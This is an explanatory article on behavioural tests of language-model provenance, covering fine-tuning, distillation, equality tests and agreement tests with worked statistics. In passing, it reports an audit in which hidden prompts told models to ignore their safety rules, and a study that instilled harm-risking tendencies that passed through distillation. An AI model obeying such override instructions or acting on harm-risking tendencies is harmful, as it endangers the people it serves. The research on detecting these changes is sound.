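# Black-box behavioural tests of whether one language model derives from another

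## What it means for one language model to derive from another

A large language model is a program that predicts text using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. One language model derives from another when its developer started from the other's weights instead of random ones. Developers commonly do this because training a large model from nothing can cost millions of dollars, while adapting an existing one costs a small fraction of that. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and found sprawling family trees that vary widely in size and shape.

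Model parentage is poorly recorded. On Hugging Face, a developer may name the parent model or leave the field blank, and nobody checks. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of repositories on the site at 2.9 million in July 2026, and cites an earlier survey by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

A developer may leave a model's parent unlisted through neglect, but sometimes a developer falsely claims to have trained a model from scratch. Behavioural provenance tests are meant to detect such false claims. The tester sends the same inputs to the suspect model and to the model it may derive from (the candidate parent), then checks whether their outputs agree more than those of unrelated models would.

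### From a prompt to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This makes the probabilities positive and makes them sum to 1. To write a sentence, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process.

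The picking can work in more than one way. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every logit *u* by τ before the softmax, so token *i* gets probability

exp(*uᵢ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*uⱼ*/τ).

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for the prompt "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words:

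| Next word | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Temperature changes the gaps between the words' probabilities but not their ranking. It still matters a good deal to a tester, because at τ = 1 two draws from this same distribution match only about a third of the time, so a single mismatch between a suspect and its candidate parent provides almost no evidence. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, point out that a tester can still recover the most likely token by sending the same prompt repeatedly and keeping the most frequent answer, though this takes more queries.

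A model's logits are computed from its weights. In pretraining, a developer starts with random weights and runs an enormous amount of text through the model. At each position, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that came next, uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and the model a company releases is one of these checkpoints.

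### Ways to build one model from another

The most familiar way to derive one model from another is fine-tuning, which means taking an existing model's checkpoint and training it further, usually on a smaller and narrower set of text. A variant that takes less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Both start from the parent's weights, so much of the parent's behaviour carries over.

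In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) measured how much reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, changed the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B. The team compared the original model with two trained versions at every token of solutions the trained versions had written to contest mathematics problems. The gap between the original and trained distributions was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, changed these distributions noticeably more.

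These percentages probably overstate how much resemblance comes from derivation. Many tokens in a mathematical solution are nearly determined by the text before them, and the positions that training left unchanged were largely ones where the model was already confident, so an unrelated but competent model would agree at many of them too. A provenance test needs agreement at positions where several continuations are plausible, which is why Nikolić and colleagues avoid prompts like "To be or not to".

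Further pretraining is the same procedure with far more text, and it can change the child model a great deal. Llemma, a mathematics model, started as Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, could still link the two by their weights, but this doesn't show whether the outputs stay as recognisable after so much training.

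Merging combines the weights of several models, matrix by matrix, without any training. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, every mainstream method is a weighted average or something close to it. The models are usually fine-tunes of one base, and their weights point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, where 1 means identical direction), so the average stays close to all of them. A merged model has several parents, so the question of which model it derives from may have no good single answer.

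Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding the weights shifts the logits a little, which should matter mainly where two tokens were nearly tied. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got a cosine similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

A developer can prune a model by removing whole layers or making layers narrower, and then typically trains what remains to repair the damage. That training starts from the parent's weights. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to get the starting weights for its small Llama 3.2 models, and Zhu and colleagues could identify which layer of the larger model each layer of the small ones came from.

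In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", either the text it writes or the probabilities it gives to each token. The student does not need any of the teacher's weights, and it may come from another company and have a different architecture. It can still acquire the teacher's behaviour, including behaviour that the student's developer did not intend to copy.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of one Qwen model, one inclined to risk harming people for a business objective and one inclined to avoid that risk. They had both versions answer ordinary science questions, kept only the correct answers, and trained student models on one version's answers or the other's. They then tested the students on workplace decisions. A student built on IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 52% of scenarios if its teacher was the harm-avoiding version, and in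 28% if its teacher was the other version. The same Granite model showed little difference when the teachers were a pair of Mistral models.

The effect seems to be much stronger between closely related models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made small teacher models favour a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained students on the numbers. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any student in the comparison group did. When teacher and student differed in both their random starting weights and the order of their training text, 19% did. The median shift among those students was 35.3 percentage points for copies and 0.8 for the others.

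A student model can also inherit its teacher's mistakes. *ErrOPD* (2026) reports that, in a form of distillation where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, a Qwen3 student readily picked up a teacher's error if it already made that error in 0.11% of its samples, but not if it didn't make the error at the start. The threshold varied between pairs of models.

None of these experiments ran a provenance test, so they show that traits can pass from teacher to student but not whether a test would mistake a student for a descendant. That risk is serious enough that the definition of derivation matters. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began from separate random weights, even if one then trained on the other's outputs. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) includes distilled models in its benchmark of related pairs, but in at least one case it also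 goes by the origin of the weights, listing a Mistral model trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model under Mistral. On the usual definition, this model *derives* from Mistral and is a *distillation* of DeepSeek's model, and its behaviour may well resemble both.

### Who wants to know

Licensors have an obvious reason to ask whether another model derives from theirs. Nikolić and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that spends heavily on a model and releases it with restrictions on commercial use, and a startup that fine-tunes it, renames it and claims to have pretrained it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites two real cases. The makers of Llama3-V withdrew it in 2024 after acknowledging that they had built on another team's model without proper attribution. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named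 Miqu, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by a customer's employee.

Derivation also matters when an audit finds a backdoor or a privacy problem in a widely used base model, because an organisation then has to work out which of its other models descend from it and withdraw, retrain or patch them. A security team would usually rather check one model too many than miss an affected one, whereas a licensor about to accuse a competitor should worry more about a false alarm.

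Regulators also have a reason to care whether one model derives from another. A rule that applies above a certain amount of training compute can depend on whether separately declared training jobs belong to one lineage and must have their compute added together.

### Testing weights and testing outputs

Zhu and colleagues' method requires the weights of both models. It uses the fact that the units within a neural network layer have no natural order, so shuffling them and adjusting their connections to match doesn't change what the network computes. If two models began from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has no particular reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning preserves the order, so units with the same number in a parent and child should resemble each other. The test pairs up the two models' units by similarity and checks whether the pairing follows the original numbering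 more closely than a random shuffle would. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, it found all 69 related pairs.

Someone can easily defeat this test by fine-tuning the model and then shuffling its units, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that realigns the units first, but it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee. Shuffling does not affect a test that uses only outputs.

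Weights can also show which model came first. Most pairwise similarity scores are the same in either order, so a high score doesn't show which model is the parent, or whether the two are siblings with a common parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model from the same family to the comparison. The differences in weights between a parent and each of two children usually point in quite different directions, while the differences between one child and its parent and sibling point in more similar directions. Using this asymmetry, the method got the order of parent and child right in 95.3% of decisions, across 176 models from 16 families.

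Tests that compare weights cannot detect distillation, because it does not copy any weights from one model to the other. Distillation may leave a trace in the outputs, which helps in detecting it but makes it harder to prove from outputs that weights were reused.

The main reason to test outputs is that the tester may have nothing else to test. Many commercial models run on the company's own machines, and customers reach them through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text. A company under suspicion has little reason to hand over its weights. The tester therefore has black-box access, which means seeing the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or internal activations. Some services also return probabilities for the most likely tokens, while others return only the finished text. The tester often has more access to one model than to the other. Zhang and colleagues assume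 that the tester can see the logits of the candidate parent, since a licensor owns it, but only written answers from the suspect. Those answers come from the whole deployment, including any hidden instructions that the service adds to each prompt, rather than from the model alone.

A developer can make a model easier to identify later by planting a mark before release, such as an odd reply to a secret phrase. Xu and colleagues call such marks invasive fingerprints, and distinguish them from intrinsic fingerprints, which a model has without anyone planting them. If a model was released without a planted mark, a regulator who examines it later has to rely on its ordinary behaviour. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) objects that methods which judge independence by the similarity of outputs are "not always reliable".

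### The statistics of a provenance test

Suppose an unrelated control model gives the same next token as a suspect model on 30% of prompts. The tester's null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence has to overcome, is that the candidate parent also agrees with the suspect 30% of the time. The tester tries 100 prompts and finds 45 matches. If the null hypothesis were true and the prompts were independent, 45 or more matches would occur in about one in a thousand such trials, so the p-value is about 0.001.

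The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least this extreme if the suspect were innocent, so a value of 0.001 does not mean that the suspect has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being innocent. Rejecting the null hypothesis here shows only that the candidate parent agrees with the suspect more than one particular control does. Similar training text could produce that greater agreement without any derivation, as Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge.

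To learn how often a method is right, researchers run it on many pairs whose history they already know. Here is an invented set of 100 pairs, 20 related and 80 unrelated, sorted by how often the two models in a pair agree:

| Agreement | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 12 | 0 |
| 50% to 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% to 50% | 2 | 16 |
| Below 40% | 0 | 60 |

Suppose the tester flags every pair with agreement above 50%. That catches 18 of the 20 related pairs, a true positive rate (or recall) of 90%. It also flags 4 of the 80 unrelated pairs, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are related, here 18 out of 22, or 82%.

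A test's precision, the share of flagged pairs that are actually related, depends on how common related pairs are among those tested. If 20 of 1,000 pairs are related, a test that catches 90% of related pairs and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated ones will flag 18 related pairs and 49 unrelated ones, for a precision of 27%. Screening a whole model library against one parent is much closer to this situation than to a benchmark in which related pairs are common.

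All these figures depend on the cut-off. AUC, which doesn't require choosing one, is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives an AUC of about 0.98 if ties within a row count as half. But AUC averages over all cut-offs, so it can hide poor performance at the strict ones used to make accusations. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the best true positive rate a method can reach while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of unrelated pairs. With 80 unrelated pairs, 1% is less than one pair, so the tester can't wrongly flag any and has to raise the cut-off to 60%. At that cut-off, the test finds only 12 of the 20 related pairs, despite its AUC of 0.98.

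## Stating the claim and choosing a test

A claim that one model "is really" another could mean at least four things. The company offering the first model may be running the second under a new name. It may have started from the second model's weights and trained further. It may have trained its own model on text the second model generated. Or the two companies may have trained on much the same data, which often gives nobody grounds for complaint. People confuse these claims because all four situations can produce similar outputs, but each claim needs its own null hypothesis.

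| Claim | Null hypothesis | Evidence against the null |
|---|---|---|
| The two models are the same | For every prompt, both models give each possible answer with the same probability | Their answers differ by more than the luck of sampling would explain |
| The developer built the suspect from the parent's weights | The developer did not use the parent's weights | The suspect agrees with the parent more than unrelated models do, or reflects random events in the parent's training |
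| The developer trained the suspect on the parent's outputs | The developer did not use those outputs | The suspect predicts the parent's text unusually well, or its own text carries the parent's watermark |
| Both developers trained on similar data | The suspect's developer did not use the parent's dataset | The suspect does better on text from that dataset than on equivalent text left out of it |

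When the claim is that two models are the same, the null hypothesis is that they are the same, so a small p-value is evidence against the claim. For the other claims, a small p-value is evidence against the suspect's developer, because the null hypothesis is that the developer is innocent. The null hypothesis for similar data is also narrower than the claim, because similarity is a matter of degree and a test can only reject a definite hypothesis.

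### Testing whether two models are the same

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) considers a company that pays for access to Meta's Llama and wants to know whether the provider is serving the model Meta released or a cheaper, compressed version. The company sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers came from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

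Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows so many different 50-token answers that a few hundred of them may not include the same answer twice, even if they all came from one model. The tester therefore learns very little from counting exact repeats and needs a way to measure partial resemblance.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, does this with a kernel, which is a function *k* that scores how alike two answers are. The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let *y* and *y′* be answers drawn at random from the trusted copy, *z* and *z′* answers drawn from the service, and E the average over such draws. Then

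MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

The first two terms measure how alike answers are within each model, and the last measures how alike they are between models. If the models are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Here is an invented example with one prompt, "The weather today is", and answers of two words:

| Source | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
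|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | very hot | very hot | very cold |
| Service | very cold | quite cold | quite cold |

The three pairs of answers from the trusted copy match in 2, 1 and 1 positions, for an average of 4/3. The service's three pairs also average 4/3. The nine pairs that take one answer from each source have 6 matches in total, for an average of 2/3. The estimated MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

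To judge whether an MMD of 4/3 is large, the tester can pool the six answers and split them into two groups of three in every possible way. Of the 20 splits, 4 give an MMD of at least 4/3, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.2. The two sets of answers look quite different, but there are too few answers to rule out chance. Three answers per model can never give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1, because swapping the two groups leaves the MMD unchanged.

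Real tests use more answers and a random selection of shuffles. A tester who can sample freely from the trusted copy can instead draw *both* sets of answers from it many times and see how large an MMD arises by chance. Gao and colleagues mostly did this.

The position-counting kernel can't distinguish two models when each word is as common at each position in one model's answers as in the other's. An appendix to *Model Equality Testing* proves this. Suppose one model answers "very hot" half the time and "quite cold" half the time, while another splits its answers evenly between "very cold" and "quite hot". The models never give the same answer, but the MMD is zero. Other kernels can distinguish such models, but in the paper's experiments they needed more samples to detect the same changes.

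Gao and colleagues tested the method on five Llama and Mistral models. They compared each original model with compressed versions and with a version that added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its text. Each test used 25 prompts, all snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each model, with up to 50 tokens per answer. At a 5% significance level, the median power, or probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, was 77.4%.

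That median covers a wide range. The test detected the change every time when the weights of Llama 3.1 8B were stored in 4 bits, but only 8% of the time when they were stored in 8 bits, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. For the older Llama 3 8B, it detected the 8-bit change 79% of the time. A tester who finds no difference therefore needs to know which differences the test could have detected.

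### A test that needs one answer per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs fewer repeated queries to the service. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times. Sending each prompt to the service only once makes the test harder for the provider to spot, but the tester must have the reference model's weights, or at least its full token probabilities.

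For each answer, the tester finds the rank of every token among the trusted copy's predictions for that position, where 1 is the most likely token. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a high score means the answer contains tokens that are unlikely under the trusted copy. The tester then calculates what fraction of the trusted copy's own 100 answers score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, its answer comes from the same distribution as those 100, so this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

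Over *n* prompts, the tester sorts the fractions from smallest to largest, writes them *r*₁ to *rₙ*, and measures how unevenly they are spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *rᵢ*)².

With four prompts, the evenly spread fractions 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of about 0.02. Fractions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61, because the service's answers are consistently among those the trusted copy is least likely to produce. A larger statistic gives a smaller p-value.

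Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared this rank test with MMD, giving each test 100 queries to the service. They simulated a dishonest provider that answers only some queries with a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over every share of substituted queries from none to all. When the substitute was a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and MMD 0.21. For Llama 3.2 3B, the two were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral.

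A tester has more information if a service returns token probabilities as well as text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test for model changes that uses the top few probabilities for a single output token on one short prompt. This can work because fine-tuning or quantisation typically affects all of a model's weights, so even a prompt unrelated to the change may reveal it.

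### Why a difference does not refute derivation

Fine-tuning changes a model's outputs, so a fine-tuned model should fail an equality test against its parent. A developer accused of copying therefore can't show that the models are unrelated by running an equality test and getting a tiny p-value.

Even a little fine-tuning can change a model enough for a test to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), their test detected the change more than half the time, even when they trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text.

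A service can fail a test without any change to the weights, because a different temperature or a hidden instruction is enough. Zhu, Ye and colleagues added secret prompts that told models to ignore their safety rules, and their test reliably detected every one. They also found that MMD flagged one provider's Mistral model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

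The size of the difference between two models' outputs doesn't show whether one model derives from the other. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama services in summer 2024 and flagged 11 as different from Meta's originals. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B and Meta's original was 0.03, about the same as between the original and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who read MMD as a measure of ancestry would conclude that Perplexity's version was no more closely related to Meta's Llama than GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

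Failing to find a difference can be much more informative than finding one. In the same study, the test distinguished models from different families every time, though it missed about a quarter of the swaps between some closely related Llama models. So if a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch, and a test this powerful can't distinguish it from an existing model, it is probably a copy or something very close to one. The equality test can't rule out copying, though, because a developer could alter a copied model enough for the test to detect a difference.

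Regulators may need both tests of lineage and tests that identify a model's exact configuration. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safety assessment applies to a model as deployed, with its particular settings and instructions, while methods for tracing ownership deliberately ignore such details. Its own method asks a model to write random sequences of two words and looks for patterns in them. From 32 answers, it picked the right configuration 77% of the time, out of 237 configurations built from 25 models. This can help a regulator check whether a company is still running the version that was assessed. A test of lineage should give the same result if only the system prompt changes.

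### Two null hypotheses for derivation

Testers cannot observe the copying of weights through a behavioural test, so they have to replace the claim "the developer did not use the parent's weights" with something measurable. Researchers have done this in two quite different ways.

Nikolić and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the suspect is no more similar to the candidate parent than to the controls. Let μ be the rate at which the suspect and the candidate parent choose the same next token, and μᵢ the rate for the suspect and control model *i*. The null hypothesis for each control is μ ≤ μᵢ, and the tester concludes that the suspect derives from the parent only after rejecting it for every control.

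The p-value here accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts, not for a bad choice of controls. If the suspect and candidate parent both write code and the controls are general-purpose models, the baseline will be too low and ordinary similarity between coding models will look suspicious. If a control itself derives from the parent, the baseline will be too high and may hide a real copy. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't bound these errors mathematically and can only measure them by experiment.

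*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* gives an example of how this can go wrong. Pythia is a family of research models with public training data. Two of its 1.4-billion-parameter models came from separate training runs, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. On prompts from that collection, the following models chose the same next token as the first Pythia model at these rates:

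| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A fine-tuned version of it | 82.1% |
| The separately trained Pythia model | 79.8% |
| Another fine-tuned version of it | 77.1% |
| Ten models from other families | 48.8% to 64.5% |

Comparing the two separately trained models with the controls gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The statistics are sound, because these two models are more similar than the controls, even though neither derives from the other. A different cut-off wouldn't help, since any cut-off low enough to flag both fine-tuned versions would also flag the separately trained model. The prompts probably worsened the problem, because they came from text that both Pythia models had trained on.

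The same paper uses a different null hypothesis, that the suspect is statistically independent of the parent's training run. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. A model built without any contact with that run can reflect the shuffle only by coincidence, however similar its training data is. The tester can calculate the exact probability of this coincidence by working out how often a fresh shuffle would fit the suspect as well as the real one does.

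The test checks whether the suspected derivative finds text more predictable if it came later in the parent's training. Testing each of two separately trained Pythia models against the other's training order gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.96, neither of which suggested a connection. The calculation doesn't require controls, and shared public data no longer adequately explains a tiny p-value.

For a serious accusation, the better null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the parent's training run. Testing this requires the parent's training data and its order, which few developers publish. Rejecting the hypothesis doesn't prove that anyone copied weights. A student model trained on the parent's outputs also depends on the parent's training run, because the order of the data influenced the weights that produced those outputs. Distillation may, however, leave too little trace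 of that order for a test to detect.

### Testing for distillation and shared data

Equality is also the wrong standard for distillation. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that a developer who distils a model is not trying to reproduce the teacher exactly, so unequal outputs don't show that distillation failed or that it never happened. Researchers can again either compare the suspect with innocent models or look for signs of a random event that could not have affected innocent models.

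Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, made the innocent models themselves. They took Llama 3.2 3B and trained 50 "shadow" copies on a Qwen model's written reasoning, and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then measured how well each copy predicted the Qwen model's reasoning, and where a suspect fell between the two groups. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of independent shadows that score at least as high as the suspect) / (number of independent shadows + 1).

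With 50 independent shadow models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 requires training at least 999.

Single questions barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUC of at most 0.67, but adding up the evidence from 500 questions separated them perfectly. The conditions were favourable, though, since the method assumes that the tester knows some of the suspect's training questions and that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the tester. All the innocent suspects had learned from reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would classify a model distilled from a different teacher. The method might well wrongly flag such a model, since it too would have learned to write out its reasoning.

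*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) also trains stand-in models, one for the teacher and one for each suspect, and compares their internal patterns. It reports 100% accuracy using only text from the original models. That figure measures accuracy on a particular set of known cases and does not provide a p-value for a new case.

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) base their test on a random event instead. Some companies watermark their models' text by steering the random draw of each token with a secret key, without changing the overall probabilities. According to the paper, Anthropic has done this for Claude models released since August 2026. A model trained on this text can pick up a faint trace of the key. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model's outputs contain no information about the key.

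To test whether a suspect model learned from a teacher's watermarked text, the verifier generates text from the teacher under the real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys. For each key, the verifier calculates how training on that text would change a small separate model, and compares this with the change that training on the suspect's text would cause. If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is just another random key, and it has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a closer match than every decoy.

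At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of distilled models when the watermark used the fewest preceding tokens and 45% when it used the most. An earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The method works only if the teacher's owner added the watermark before the distillation. A positive result shows only that the teacher's text got into the suspect's training data, and a developer might have collected some of that text from the web without querying the teacher.

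*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes dataset inference, a method from Maini and colleagues that can test for shared training data. The owner of a dataset sets aside a random part of it before training. If the suspect model does better on the part used for training than on the part set aside, its developer probably used the dataset or a model trained on it. The owner must keep the part set aside secret, because a developer who had it could train on both parts and remove the difference. The result alone can't show whether the developer copied weights or data.

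### Matching the test to the available access

The table below lists the tests by claim and by what each requires besides the ability to query the suspect, which they all need. The agreement and training-order tests have their own later sections.

| Claim | What the tester needs | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Text from both models | MMD test (Gao and colleagues) |
| Same model | Text from the suspect; the candidate parent's weights or full token probabilities | Rank-based uniformity test (Zhu, Ye and colleagues) |
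| Same model | Top token probabilities from both models | Single-token comparison (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) |
| Built from the parent's weights | Text from the suspect, the candidate parent and controls | Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) |
| Built from the parent's weights | The parent's training data in order; token probabilities from the suspect, or estimates of them from its text | Training-order test (*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*) |
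| Trained on the parent's outputs | Text from the parent; text or token probabilities from the suspect; some of the suspect's training questions; the means to train shadow models | Shadow-model test (Chen and Du) |
| Trained on the parent's outputs | Text from the suspect; a parent with watermarked outputs, and its secret key | Watermark test (Chang and colleagues) |
| Trained on the parent's data | The parent's training data and a secret held-out part; a measure of the suspect's performance on both | Dataset inference |

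## Comparing next-token choices with those of unrelated models

Nikolić and colleagues' agreement test, Model Provenance Testing, is based on the observation that fine-tuning takes little compute because it changes little in the model. Where a sentence could continue in many ways, a fine-tuned model should still often pick the same next word as its parent. The main difficulty is deciding how much agreement is suspicious, because unrelated models also agree often.

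### Collecting the answers

The tester first needs a large set of unfinished sentences with no obvious next word. Nikolić and colleagues had five commercial chat models write theirs, each five to twenty words long. One was "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", which could continue with "manuscript", "document", "scroll", "bones" or many other words, so two models choosing the same word is some evidence that they are related. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, produced more than 100,000 such prompts for about $22.

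The tester sends every prompt to the suspect, the candidate parent and each control, and keeps only the first token of each answer. The tester then counts how often each other model's token matches the suspect's.

Longer answers would give more text per query, but once two models choose different words, they are continuing different sentences, so most later mismatches result from the first.

Model families also split words into tokens differently. If one model produces "manuscript" as a single token and another starts with "manus", they count as disagreeing even though both were about to write the same word. This lowers the agreement between the suspect and controls from other families. A suspect whose developer reused only the candidate parent's vocabulary could therefore wrongly appear to derive from that model. Comparing whole words would avoid this problem.

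### Choosing the controls

Nikolić and colleagues recommend controls that match the candidate parent's purpose as closely as possible. For a French model that writes Python code, the best controls are other French models that write Python, followed by other French models and other Python models.

Suggested controls for a general model such as Llama 3.2 1B are Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2 1.5B. Llama 3.2 3B is a very strict control because it is closely related to the 1B model, and a suspect has to agree with the 1B model noticeably more than with the 3B model. GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, is a much less strict control.

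In their experiments, Nikolić and colleagues used all the popular pretrained models in each benchmark as controls. They did not match the controls because they wanted to find out whether a tester could do without expert selection.

### From agreement rates to a verdict

Suppose a tester uses 1,000 prompts. The suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 45% of them and with three controls on 38%, 35% and 30%. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the parent no more than with that control. A z-test divides the gap between the two rates by the amount the gap would typically vary by chance. For the nearest control, the average of the two rates is 0.415, so

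z = (0.45 − 0.38) / √(2 × 0.415 × 0.585 / 1,000) = 0.07 / 0.022 ≈ 3.2.

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.0007.

Running several tests gives several chances of a false alarm. The Holm–Bonferroni correction compensates by setting stricter thresholds for the smaller p-values. With *m* controls and an overall significance level of 0.05, the *k*-th smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1).

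| Control | Agreement with suspect | z | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 38% | 3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |
| Second nearest | 35% | 4.6 | 0.000003 | 0.025 |
| Furthest | 30% | 6.9 | below 0.00000001 | 0.017 |

All three p-values pass, so the tester concludes that the suspect derives from the candidate parent. If a fourth control had agreed with the suspect on 43% of prompts, its z would have been 0.9 and its p-value 0.18, and the tester could not have drawn a conclusion, however rarely the other three controls agreed with the suspect.

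The correction is stricter than necessary. A verdict is wrong only if some control really agrees with the suspect at least as much as the parent does. The parent would have to beat that control too, which happens by chance at most 5% of the time even without the correction, however many other controls there are. In practice the correction rarely matters, because the nearest control usually determines the result and is tested at the full 0.05 threshold anyway.

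### Pairing the prompts

The z-test above treats the 45% and the 38% as if they came from two separate sets of prompts. They came from the same set, and the tester can use that. Suppose the 1,000 prompts divide like this:

| | Control matches suspect | Control does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Parent matches suspect | 320 | 130 |
| Parent does not match | 60 | 490 |

On 320 prompts both models matched the suspect, and on 490 neither did. These 810 prompts give no information about which model is closer to it. On the other 190, exactly one of the two matched. If the suspect were equally close to both, each of those 190 prompts would be a coin toss, and the parent would win about 95 of them, give or take 6.9 (the standard deviation, √190/2). It won 130, which is 35 more than expected. Statisticians call this McNemar's test, and usually write it as

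z = (130 − 60) / √(130 + 60) ≈ 5.1.

The p-value is 0.0007 with the unpaired test and about 0.0000002 with the paired test, for the same answers and the same seven-point gap. The unpaired test gives weaker evidence because it allows for chance variation in the difficulty of the sampled prompts. That variation raises or lowers both rates together, so it has little effect on the gap.

Pairing makes no difference if the two models' matches are independent. Both would then match the suspect on about 171 prompts (45% of 38% of 1,000), leaving 279 matched only by the parent and 209 only by the control, and McNemar's test would also give a z of 3.2. With real models, z should nearly always be higher, because some sentences are easier than others for every model.

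Nikolić and colleagues used the unpaired test, while Qiu and colleagues base their test on differences within each prompt. Qiu and colleagues ran both methods on the same benchmark of 100 related and 100 unrelated model pairs. The original method had 97% precision and 89% recall, and the new method had 99% and 92%. Pairing may explain only part of the improvement, since the new method also compares all the models jointly.

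### When there are several possible parents

An investigator may suspect that a model is a copy without knowing which model its developer copied. For this case, Nikolić and colleagues find which of the candidates and controls agrees most with the suspect. The investigator reports that model as the parent only if it is a candidate and agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other model does, including the other candidates. Running the basic test on each candidate separately would add another chance of a false alarm with each test.

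That last requirement can make the test miss a real copy. If a developer made the suspect by merging two models in equal parts, it may agree with both about equally, so neither beats the other and the tester names no parent. The same can happen when the list of candidates includes both the suspect's parent and its grandparent.

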